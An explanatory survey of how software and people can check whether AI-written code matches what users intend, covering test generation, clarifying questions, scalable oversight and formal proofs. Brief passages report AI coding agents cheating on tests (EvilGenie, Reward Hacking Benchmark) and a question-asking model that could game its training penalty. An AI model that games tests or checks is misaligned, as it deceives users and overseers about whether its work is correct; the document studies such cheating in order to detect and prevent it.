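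Jiang and colleagues found that inputs written by a model worked better than random ones, but the software can use both. Running the candidates on both kinds of input takes some computing time, and any difference between their outputs can become a question for the user.

A model that proposes or checks answers should work without the code. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) describes a game in which Alice moves first and should win, but a faulty program names Bob. A model given both the rules and the code followed the code and accepted Bob, but it found the mistake when given only the rules, the input and the output. Across two sets of problems, hiding the code improved the match between the models' verdicts and the truth by up to 39%. The models were small, and the method discards any input that crashes the program, so it can miss a program that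 crashes when it shouldn't.

The safest questions often rely very little on wording. "Should [3, 1, 3, 2] become [3, 1, 2] or [1, 2]?" is much harder to misunderstand than "Should the result have no repeats?" If a question has to describe general behaviour, fixed templates like FlashProg's can supply the English without help from the model that wrote the code.

Finally, the random sample of real cases described earlier has to stay hidden from the model until it has submitted the program, so that the model cannot fit the program to those cases.

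Hidden tests are not especially good at proving that an agent cheated, because an honest mistake can fail them too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model acting as a judge was very effective in clear cases, and that hidden tests added little. But the shop owner doesn't need to know whether the agent cheated or made a mistake, since either is a good reason to reject the program.

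It also helps to keep the agent away from the tests and records that decide whether its work passes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple protections of this kind cut cheating by 88% without making the agents less successful at their tasks. They don't prevent honest mistakes or cover cases nobody thought to check.

None of these precautions will catch a misreading that every model shares and no check tests. The user can guard against the most obvious misreadings by writing down an example or two before seeing any program or proposed answer. For instance, stating that [3, 1, 3, 2] should become [1, 2] rules out "keep one copy".

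## From single functions to whole applications

An example such as "[3, 1, 3, 2] should become [1, 2]" takes a few seconds to write because the program takes one list and returns another. Few applications are that simple. On a website where staff book meeting rooms, for instance, whether the site should accept a booking depends on who has already booked the room, so the input is everything people have done on the site so far, not just the new request.

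### Sequences of actions

A test of an application needs starting data and a sequence of actions. The output is what the screen shows and what the database contains at the end. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a booking site as an example. One test is to choose a room, fill in the form and check that the booking's status has changed. The site must also prevent two people from booking the same room for overlapping times, a rule that may not be in the request.

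Three versions of the site might handle that rule differently:

| Actions | A: compares only start times | B: compares whole bookings | C: like B, but never frees a cancelled slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana books 10:00–11:00, then Ben asks for 10:00–11:00 | Refuses Ben | Refuses Ben | Refuses Ben |
| Ana books 10:00–11:00, then Ben asks for 10:30–11:30 | Accepts Ben | Refuses Ben | Refuses Ben |
| Ana books 10:00–11:00 and cancels, then Ben asks for 10:00–11:00 | Accepts Ben | Accepts Ben | Refuses Ben |

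The first sequence doesn't distinguish between the versions, the second shows that A is wrong, and the third shows that C is wrong. Anyone who has booked a room can say what should happen in each, but software has to find these sequences first. A site with 20 possible actions has 3.2 million sequences of five actions (20⁵), before counting what people type into the forms.

A website can display "Booked" without saving the booking, so checking only the screen can miss the error. Such a site would fail the tests described in *FullStack-Agent* (2026), in which an AI agent clicks through a website and the software then checks the database log as well.

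Unstated rules are especially easy to miss. Kong and colleagues had language models write checklists for 100 web applications and then carry out the checks. The checklists covered 76% to 83% of the features that human testers had listed, but only 40% to 54% of the rules, such as a ban on double booking. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones probably do better.

### The price of a complete candidate

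APEL sampled 4,000 candidate queries for each database request. Generating that many candidate applications would be too expensive. In *Vibe Code Bench* by Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026), the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, took 76 minutes and $11.91 to build one web application from a description. At that price, 50 candidates would cost about $600, and 4,000 almost $48,000.

Comparing the candidates is also difficult, because one may have a button where another has a menu. Tran and colleagues therefore describe each test in ordinary language (create an account, write a post, comment on it, sign out) and have an AI agent carry it out in a browser. The verdicts depend on which model judges. Some pairs of models agreed on 94% of the steps and others on only 32%, so an apparent difference between two candidates may be a judging error.

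It takes less work to vary one decision at a time. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026), a model lists the points that a request leaves open. For each point, the model writes two small throwaway programs that differ only there, and the software looks for an input that gives them different outputs. For example, a request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere leaves open what to do with a negative radius. For a radius of −2, one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51. Both programs return the same result for a radius of 3.5, so asking the user about that input wouldn't settle the point.

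With each of two models, this procedure found an input that separated the two readings on 37 of 40 tasks. Mitsui also had models write 600 sets of ordinary tests, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that could tell the readings apart. For the booking site, the method would require two versions of the overlap rule instead of two complete websites, but Mitsui tested it only on single functions.

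### Which behaviour should change

Most programming work changes software that already exists, as Lahiri points out. The user then wants some behaviour to change and the rest to stay as it is. The old version is useful here because it gives the new one something to be compared with. Let R be the set of inputs for which the user wants a different result, and D the set for which the old and new versions actually give different results. Then

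unwanted changes = inputs in D but not in R

missed changes = inputs in R but not in D.

Suppose a shop owner asks for a 10% discount for returning customers. If the new version of the program also gives the discount to a new customer who pays with a gift card, that order is an unwanted change. If it leaves out returning customers who order by phone, those orders are missed changes. Software can search for the orders where the two versions differ (D) by running both, but only the shop owner knows which orders should change (R). The comparison cannot reveal a missed change, because both versions treat that order the same way. To find one, the shop owner has to try an order that should have changed.

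*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) presents a tool that looks for differences in how code behaves before and after a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code. The tool traces each changed function back to something an outside user can call, and a language model writes tests that start from there. The tool runs the tests on both versions, then gives the model the changed lines that have not yet run. It found a difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests, taking about 16 minutes and costing about four cents per pull request on average.

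Most of these differences are intended. In 70 cases, only DiffTestGen found a difference. A language model compared those differences with the programmers' descriptions of their changes and flagged seven pull requests for breaking something that used to work. Five of the seven had. The researchers did not inspect the other 63, so it is unknown how many broken features the model missed. DiffTestGen also handles only small changes to Python code, in at most three files.

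*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends treating a difference in behavior between two versions as a question to look into, because both may be correct. For the shop owner, the question could be: "A new customer with a gift card used to pay $40 for this order and would now pay $36. Did you want that?"

Software can also ask users questions before anyone writes the code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads the request and the existing code, then asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a conference website should hide reviewers' names from authors. Aporia keeps the answers in a list that the user can edit, and writes tests for each one. One test checks that a reviewer assigned to papers 2 and 3 can open the page for paper 3.

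In a study, 14 people who could program changed this website once with Aporia and once with Claude Code, then described from memory how their versions behaved. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared to 12.1% for Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, although those users could still open the papers' PDF files.

Aporia shows five questions at a time because early testers felt overwhelmed by too many at once, but a whole application raises far more than five.

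### Thirteen hours of questions

Suppose an application leaves 500 choices open, such as how long a booking can last and who can cancel it. Barnaby and colleagues measured 48 seconds per question for Socrates. At that rate, if each choice takes two questions, the user will spend more than 13 hours answering.

Accuracy is an even bigger problem. At the 88.5% accuracy that people reached with Socrates, ten independent answers will all be correct only about 30% of the time (0.885¹⁰), and 1,000 answers will include about 115 mistakes. To have a 90% chance of getting all 1,000 right, a person could make only about one mistake in 9,500 answers.

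The software therefore has to ask much less. Suppose 300 of the choices have a sensible default and are easy to reverse, such as the colour of a button. Of the other 200, suppose 150 repeat a choice that the user has already made, such as who may see a customer's address. The savings would be:

| | Choices to ask about | Time | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 500 | 13 hours 20 minutes | 115 |
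| Use defaults for 300 choices | 200 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 46 |
| Also reuse answers for 150 choices | 50 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 12 |

To decide which choices to leave to a default, the software can estimate

expected loss = probability that the default is wrong × cost of the mistake.

If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, a question that takes 48 seconds costs $0.40. A button colour that has a 10% chance of being wrong and would cost $2 to change has an expected loss of $0.20, so it isn't worth asking about. A refund rule that has a 2% chance of being wrong and would cost $500 has an expected loss of $10, so it probably is worth asking about.

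But automatically accepting the user's answer could do harm. If a question has two options, and a user who is wrong 11.5% of the time rejects a default that is right 98% of the time, Bayes' rule gives only a 14% chance that the default is wrong. The software should ask again in another form before it changes anything. Three such rejections would raise the probability to 90%, if the user's mistakes are independent.

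In practice, the software would have to estimate these probabilities and costs. Lahiri lists this as an open problem and calls for ways to rank questions by the bugs they would prevent, without generating every possible program first.

Some users don't want to make certain choices. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes a tool that shows people the decisions a coding agent is making while they wait. It helped them notice what their requests had left out. But one participant, a designer who did not code, was not interested in the gaps it found in an algorithm. She had "just wanted a sign-up list with menu suggestions" and would rather have known where the agent got its fonts and spacing. The software could use a default for the algorithm and ask her only about effects she would notice, such as whether guests can see each other's names.

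Reusing an answer requires a record of it. Mitsui's records contain the unresolved point, an input for which the interpretations give different results, and the result the person chose. The model uses the record when it writes new code, and the record then serves as a test of that code. In all 210 trials, the new code gave the chosen result for the recorded input. A rule in words can leave a gap, as when "invalid input must raise an error" leaves the model to decide what counts as invalid. Every failure that Mitsui saw with rules in words came from a gap of this kind, and rules that stated their scope precisely worked as well as the records.

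Mitsui gave the models the relevant record each time, so the experiment did not test whether software can recognize when a new request raises an old question. Reusing answers also spreads mistakes. In the table, the answers needed for 50 choices settle 200, so one wrong answer could affect four parts of the application.

### A tree of decisions

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, have made the most ambitious attempt to organize such questions for a whole application. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully specify or check themselves. The method works as follows:

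1. The user makes a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".
2. A language model turns it into a tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, general requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and design.
3. The model goes through the tree one small topic at a time, asking questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking options. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
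4. After each topic, the model summarizes the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them.
5. When no topics remain, the model writes a requirements document for a coding agent to follow.

A user who says "don't care" can leave the choice to a default, but one who says "don't know" may care a great deal, for instance about how the site protects passwords, and needs a simpler question or an expert's help.

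In one session, a person was designing a tool to monitor website speed. The system asked how to define "slow", offering options such as the time until the first byte arrives. It later simplified its questions and recommended answers, which the person accepted on two questions out of three. Accepting recommendations saves effort but gives the system little information about what the person wants. The final document left out two of the three use cases in the target requirements.

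### Who was in the sandwich

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with the sandwich protocol, which Ajeya Cotra described in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried out in 2022. A non-expert steers a model that is capable of the task but may not do what the person wants. An expert who took no part in the work then judges the result. If the expert approves, the supervision method has made up for the non-expert's lack of knowledge.

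In this version, each of 37 test cases had a hidden requirements document based on a real website. The user knew what was in it, but the model being steered did not. The score was the share of the hidden requirements that the model's own document satisfied:

| Model | No questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
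| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree did best with all three models, but the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. The paper's headline figure of 54% compares the tree with free conversation on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where free conversation did worse than asking nothing. The improvement over asking nothing was 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was only about 4%. The gain on GPT-5 may also be smaller than it looks, because free conversation's scores on the five branches average 0.569, not 0.503, while the tree's average 0.670.

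Claude Opus 4.5 then built websites from the documents. The websites' average score rose from 0.338 without questions to 0.656 with the tree. Human judges, who scored only the websites that could be put online, also preferred those built with the tree. These websites still failed to meet about a third of the requirements.

Language models filled most of the human roles in this sandwiching setup. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert and could read the hidden document, so it didn't have to work out the requirements for itself. Its answers matched those of human annotators 68% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. A model also replaced the expert who judged the documents, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the websites it had built. The hidden documents were themselves written by language models, which may have made the requirements easier for another model to guess.

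The researchers hired one real non-expert, who tried the system on ten cases. Scores rose as this person answered more questions, but results from one person cannot show how well non-experts do in general.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions, penalizing it whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". This raised the average score slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536. The penalty could backfire with real users, though, because a model could avoid it by never raising dull but important subjects such as backups.

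The larger limitation is that the method settles requirements before coding starts and does not verify the code. If the user decides that only managers can cancel other people's bookings, the document will record that rule, but nothing in the method tests whether the finished site enforces it. Turning each answer into a test, as Aporia does, would help with that, but it would not catch a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues warn that their system may amplify early misunderstandings because later questions build on earlier answers, and they do not intend it for safety-critical uses.

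### Showing people something they can judge

In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that research on coding agents neglects the people who use them. Researchers mostly measure what agents can finish alone, and when they include users, they often simulate them. Simulated users tend to be too cooperative and too similar to one another, whereas real users leave things unsaid and change their minds. Wang and colleagues also argue that better agents will still need people, because harder projects involve more decisions that depend on personal taste or on facts only one person knows.

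Wang and colleagues measure how easy an agent's work is to verify by how often people's verdicts on it are correct. Tests written by the same AI may not help much with this, because the user then has to check the tests as well as the program. The researchers propose showing each user something that suits the task, such as a preview of a web page or a summary of how a program handled missing data. The same idea can be applied to the other examples:

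| Task | What to show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Design a web page | A preview on a phone and on a large screen | What the page stores |
| Clean up a data file | A summary of each step, with row counts | A wrong value in a row that was kept |
| Take bookings | A few sequences of actions, with the bookings before and after | Sequences that nobody tried |
| Control access | A grid of who can see what | A second route to the same file |

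Kasibatla and colleagues used a grid like the last one to compare what participants believed with what their code did. It covered four kinds of user and five kinds of information, so a reader could see the answers to 20 questions at once. If software had filled in the grid by logging in as each kind of user and trying to open everything, a "yes" in the cell for unrelated users and PDF files would have been hard to miss.

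Wang and colleagues make a proposal but do not test which displays lead to correct verdicts. An attractive preview could make verdicts worse if it gives people confidence in parts of the program that it doesn't show.

### More code than people can review

Someone still has to look at whatever the software shows, and people have less and less time to do so. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the developers were proposing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

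The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses bugs nobody has noticed yet, and He and colleagues caution that it also misses code that will be hard to maintain.

AI review may not solve the problem of volume. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review did not find it easier to keep up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organizations and found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI than for other changes, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor.

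Reviewers might have enough time left to answer questions about behaviour. Developers at the company each proposed about 44 changes a month. If software found a difference in 78% of them, as DiffTestGen did, and asked one 48-second question about each, a developer would spend about 28 minutes a month answering. That is probably optimistic, because the company's typical change was 61 lines long, compared with an average of 12 in DiffTestGen's main dataset. DiffTestGen also produced about 12 tests for each change in which it found a difference, and going through them all would take more than five hours a month. Many of those tests reveal the same difference, so the software should group them and ask first about the difference that could do the most damage.

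## Checking a specification by example and the code by proof

Comparing versions of a program covers only the inputs that a person or tool has tried, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. If the shop owner had a precise statement of what removing duplicates means, software could try to prove that the program meets it for every list. The attempt would fail for the program that drops every customer after the thousandth, even if nobody had thought to test a list of 1,001 customers.

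People would use examples to check the specification, and software would try to prove that the code meets it. This helps because the specification is usually much shorter than the code, and its mistakes tend to show up on small, ordinary inputs. No procedure can prove every correct program correct, but an AI system that can't find a proof can rewrite its program so that it is easier to prove.

### From one test to a whole language

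Lahiri uses the term intent formalization for turning what a user wants into specifications that software can check. They range from single tests to whole languages:

| Specification | Example | How software uses it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The common elements of [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] are [2, 3] | Runs the program on that input | One input |
| Code contract | Stop with an error if the result contains a number that is not in both lists | Checks the condition each time the program runs | Every run, as it happens |
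| Logical contract | For any two lists, the result contains exactly the numbers in both | Proves it before the program runs | Every input the contract allows |
| Domain-specific language | A field-by-field description of a network message | Generates the code from the description | Every input |

Contracts can be useful even if they are checked only while the program runs. In a collection of hundreds of real bugs from Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught about one in eight.

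Software can check code against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification itself is right, and errors in it are easy to miss. Lahiri gives an example in which the user wants to remove every number that appears more than once in a list. The specification requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input, and no other numbers. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it correctly accepts [1, 3, 4], but it also accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], in which 1 appears twice.

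### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if it accepts all correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects all wrong behaviour. Some researchers swap the terms. In a prompt from *interwhen* (2026), for instance, a postcondition is sound if it accepts only correct outputs.

Lahiri measures both properties with tests, which can happen before anyone writes the program. Each test consists of an input i and a correct output o. If S(i, o) means that the specification accepts o for i, then

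S is sound on the tests if S(i, o) is true for every test

completeness on the tests = altered outputs that S rejects ÷ all altered outputs.

An altered output is a correct output with a mistake added, such as a missing number.

GPT-4 wrote a specification for the common-elements task in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It had two conditions:

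1. x is in the result ⇒ x is in both lists
2. No number appears twice in the result

The arrow means "implies". The first condition restricts only the numbers that are in the result, so an empty result satisfies it automatically. The corrected version replaces ⇒ with ⇔, "if and only if", which also requires every shared number to be in the result. The two versions judge possible results for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] as follows:

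| Result | With "implies" | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | Accepts | Accepts |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 2] | Accepts | Accepts |

Both versions are sound on this test because they accept [2, 3]. The next four results are wrong. The version with "implies" rejects two of them, so its completeness is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%. The corrected version rejects all four, so its completeness is 100%.

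These scores depend on which mistakes the software tries. If it had only replaced numbers, giving results such as [2, 9] and [9, 3], the faulty specification would also have scored 100%. Lahiri therefore wants the alterations to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. In the full evaluation, automated checks found three specifications that the reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copy-and-paste errors.

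### A question for someone who reads no logic

The user can answer a question from the software, such as "For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], would an empty result be acceptable?", without knowing what either arrow means. Anyone who wants the common elements will say no, which rules out the version with "implies".

Software can find such questions in much the same way as it finds distinguishing inputs. For two candidate specifications S₁ and S₂, it looks for an input i and an output o such that

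S₁(i, o) ≠ S₂(i, o).

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a system that does this as its last step. In one example, two versions of a rule about inserting an item differed only when the item was null (had no value). The user's answer about that case decided between them, although in the experiments a program that knew the right specification played the user.

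If there is only one specification, the software can look for an output that the specification accepts but the program does not produce. For common elements, this might be the empty list or [3, 2]. If the user cares about order, [3, 2] reveals a missing condition; otherwise, they can accept it. To find conditions that are too strict, the software can show outputs that the specification rejects. Someone who wants [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] to give [2, 2] would then learn that the ban on repeats is wrong for them.

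The precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, needs separate questions. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair (2026) built a specification that accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one in the tests. But its precondition allowed none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle, so a useless program could satisfy the specification.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) retells a case in which an impossible condition made a false statement provable. The statement was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. A language model translated the statement into logic and made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. Asking for an example of an allowed input would have exposed the problem, because there are none.

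Small examples work less well if the specification has rare exceptions of its own. If it counted only the first 1,000 items, a question about four numbers would not reveal this, and the faulty shop program would pass the proof. A language model could easily copy such an exception from the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on incorrect programs and found that specifications went wrong more often because of the faulty code than because they were simply too weak. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs got a valid specification that matched the requirement. Like a model that proposes answers, a model that writes specifications should therefore not see the code.

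### Verified code with the wrong specification

Researchers have begun to measure how often proofs succeed even though the specification doesn't match what the programmer intended. *VerusEval* (2026) examined contracts that language models wrote for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Tests with known inputs and outputs rejected 23.6% of the contracts whose code had passed the verifier. Software could prove only 63.2% of the rest equivalent to the reference contract. Fewer than half of the verified contracts (0.764 × 0.632, or about 48%) therefore passed both checks.

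The other half were not necessarily wrong, because the mistake can be in the reference. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude compared specifications it had written in the proof language Lean with a benchmark's own. It attributed 66 of the differences to faults in the benchmark's version, 22 to two readings of the same description, and 9 to its own mistakes. Claude was judging its own work, so the last figure may be too low. More proof would not resolve the 22 ambiguous descriptions, because someone has to ask the person who wrote the request which reading they meant.

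A specification for sorting can have a flaw similar to the one in the common-elements case. It may require the output to be in increasing order but not to contain the same items as the input. *claimcheck* (2026) points out that a program that always returns an empty list would then satisfy it. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) calls this omission common and recommends combining logical rules with written descriptions and examples. In the Dafny part of the *claimcheck* data, every specification labelled defective still passed verification.

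Clarifying the request first does not always prevent such mistakes. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), before the Lean specification was written, a model could question a simulated developer who knew the reference answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 both asked the questions and wrote the specification, it failed some tasks that it had solved without asking, mostly because of errors in the postconditions. Users should therefore still check the specification with examples after answering a model's questions.

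### Studies with people

The closest test with real users is *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026). Participants described who may use shared devices and files, and software turned the descriptions into precise rules, then showed participants short scenes that tested the limits of those rules. After reading about a friend of a friend, one participant narrowed "friends" to friends on an approved list. Another added an exception after reading about a guest who needed Wi-Fi one minute before the permitted time. Five participants made no changes in response to the scenes because the scenes confirmed what they had intended.

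Participants rated the system's support for checking their rules at 4.54 out of 5 on average. This is good evidence that concrete cases can help people notice things they had not considered, but not that the final rules were right.

In a study in *PAT-Agent* (2025), people modelled systems and wrote statements about them for software to check, with or without help from an AI tool. About 30% had used the checking software or its language before. With the tool, 99.6% of the statements were accurate, and people without a background in formal methods did as well as the others. The study measured what people and the tool produced together, so we cannot tell whether those people would have noticed a wrong statement.

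In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students added missing conditions to Dafny programs, and the tests that came with the programs would pass only if the conditions were right. With AI help, the students succeeded on 85.7% of tasks. But they had six weeks of experience with Dafny, so they could read logic that a non-programmer would have to take on trust.

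None of these studies measured how often people who can't read formal logic reject a wrong specification after seeing an example. A fairly simple study could measure this by asking participants questions about specifications with known mistakes, such as the one that accepts an empty list.

### Parsers for 20 network formats

Machine proof has advanced much faster than methods for checking specifications. One early success was 3DGen, which Lahiri helped build. It writes parsers, the programs that read incoming data and check whether it has the right form. A mistake in a parser can let an attacker take over a computer by sending it a malformed message.

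In 3DGen, several AI agents read the English text of an internet standard and write a description of the message format in a small language called 3D. Software generates test messages from the description, and the agents use the results to improve the description. A tool called EverParse then turns the description into a parser in C or Rust, with a proof that the parser follows the description and uses memory safely. 3DGen has produced verified parsers for 20 standard formats, including those of DNS, which translates website names into network addresses.

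The proof starts from the 3D description, so it cannot show that the agents read the English correctly. Real messages can help check their reading. An engineer can confirm that the description accepts a message known to be valid, then change the message's length field and confirm that the description rejects it.

### Crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest project so far started from software that people had already written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal-verification firm, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers did not have to ask users what they wanted, because the libraries came with fuzz tests that check for crashes. They extended the no-crash requirement from the tested inputs to all inputs, and Claude wrote the proofs.

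OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. Reading them at ten lines a minute would take 34 years without a break. Nobody needs to read them, because the kernel of the proof checker Rocq, a small program, checks every step. The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In some cases Claude patched the bugs first and then proved the repaired version correct.

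EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the result:

| Proved | Not covered |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library | Other ways of calling the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| No crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong results that no assertion checks |
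| Single-threaded programs for RISC-V chips, on a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory | Several threads at once, other chips, and places where real Linux differs from the model |

A function that always returned an empty list of common elements would pass unless its fuzz test checked the result. Such proofs are still valuable, since almost everyone wants software not to crash and attackers often exploit memory errors. But Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties proved.

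Proofs that a program does the right thing remain rarer than proofs that it won't crash. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. Experts took years to prove that its code does exactly what its specification says. Anthropic's project took a few weeks, but crash freedom is a much weaker property.

AI systems have also started on the stronger kind. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, follows the published standard. According to kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents built their own zlib implementation and proved it correct.

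A non-programmer can state one important requirement for compression, that unpacking a file must return the original. But a program that changes nothing also meets that requirement. Showing the user a file that is 10 MB both before and after compression would reveal that the requirement doesn't cover file size.

### One rule for every sequence of actions

Proof could help most with applications, where testing every sequence of actions is impossible but a single rule can apply to all of them. Lahiri says that one good class invariant, a condition that must always hold for a whole module of code, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

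For the booking site, the rule could be that no two bookings for the same room overlap. The proof has two parts:

1. The rule holds when the site opens, because there are no bookings.
2. If the rule holds before any single action, it still holds afterwards.

Together, these show that the rule holds after any number of actions in any order, so nobody has to try the 3.2 million sequences of five actions. The version that compares only start times would fail the second part, because it accepts some overlapping bookings. The user can check the rule with one question: "Could Ana have the room from 10:00 to 11:00 and Ben from 10:30 to 11:30?"

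But the version that never frees a cancelled slot would pass, as would a site that refuses every booking. This is the same problem as with the empty list. The specification needs a second rule requiring the site to accept a request if the room is free, and a question about a cancelled booking would lead the user to add it.

The evidence for this approach comes from much simpler software. Lahiri cites a system that verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data, such as linked lists and hash maps. Verifying software that does several things at once remains an open problem.

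### Properties nobody stated

A proof covers every allowed input, so the 3/n limit from random sampling no longer applies to the property it proves. The proof doesn't cover other properties, so the booking site could satisfy both rules and still show everyone's phone number to visitors.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with mistakes of this kind, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. These mistakes rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect. The paper compares four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. A model could use such a search to suggest rules the user forgot, and the user could judge each rule from an example, such as a visitor who opens the page and sees Ana's number.

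### Assumptions about the surroundings

A proof about the booking site might assume that the server handles one request at a time. On a real server, Ana's and Ben's requests could arrive together, and the site might check the room for each of them, find it free, and save both bookings. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption would be false for that server. A user could say that the double booking is wrong, but would be unlikely to know that the proof didn't cover simultaneous requests.

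The proof may also be about a different program from the one that runs. Language models often write a simplified model of the code in a logical language and prove things about the model instead. Tolmach and Klaus describe how researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude wrote something close to the textbook version of the method Etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the real system.

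Anthropic and Theorem avoided part of this problem by proving properties of the compiled program, the instructions the chip executes. Keles notes that people then do not have to trust the compiler or a description of the original programming language, but they still have to trust the descriptions of the chip and of Linux. When a separate model is unavoidable, software can run the model and the real program on the same generated inputs and look for differences, as it does with candidate programs. This finds some mismatches with little effort but does not prove there are none.

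### From logic back to plain language

The last weak point is the translation between the logic and what the user reads. Suppose the user approves the sentence "Bookings for the same room must not overlap", but the logic treats a booking that ends at 11:00 as overlapping with one that starts at 11:00. The sentence sounds right either way, so it is clearer to ask about a concrete case: "Ana has the room from 10:00 to 11:00. Should the site refuse Ben from 11:00 to 12:00?"

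Concrete cases are also safer because software can often compute whether a specification allows them, without relying on a language model to explain the logic. This is harder for rules that refer to infinitely many values, since software cannot try them all. Lahiri used symbolic methods to evaluate such rules on particular tests, and *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) turns specifications that only a verifier could use into ones that can run on examples.

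If a language model does have to explain a specification, it may describe what the user asked for instead of what the logic requires. The tool in *claimcheck* therefore makes reading the specification and judging whether it matches the request separate steps, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to keep them apart. An accurate reading of the faulty sorting specification would be "the output is in increasing order". The user could then ask what happens to the items, or the software could show them an empty list as an output that meets the specification.
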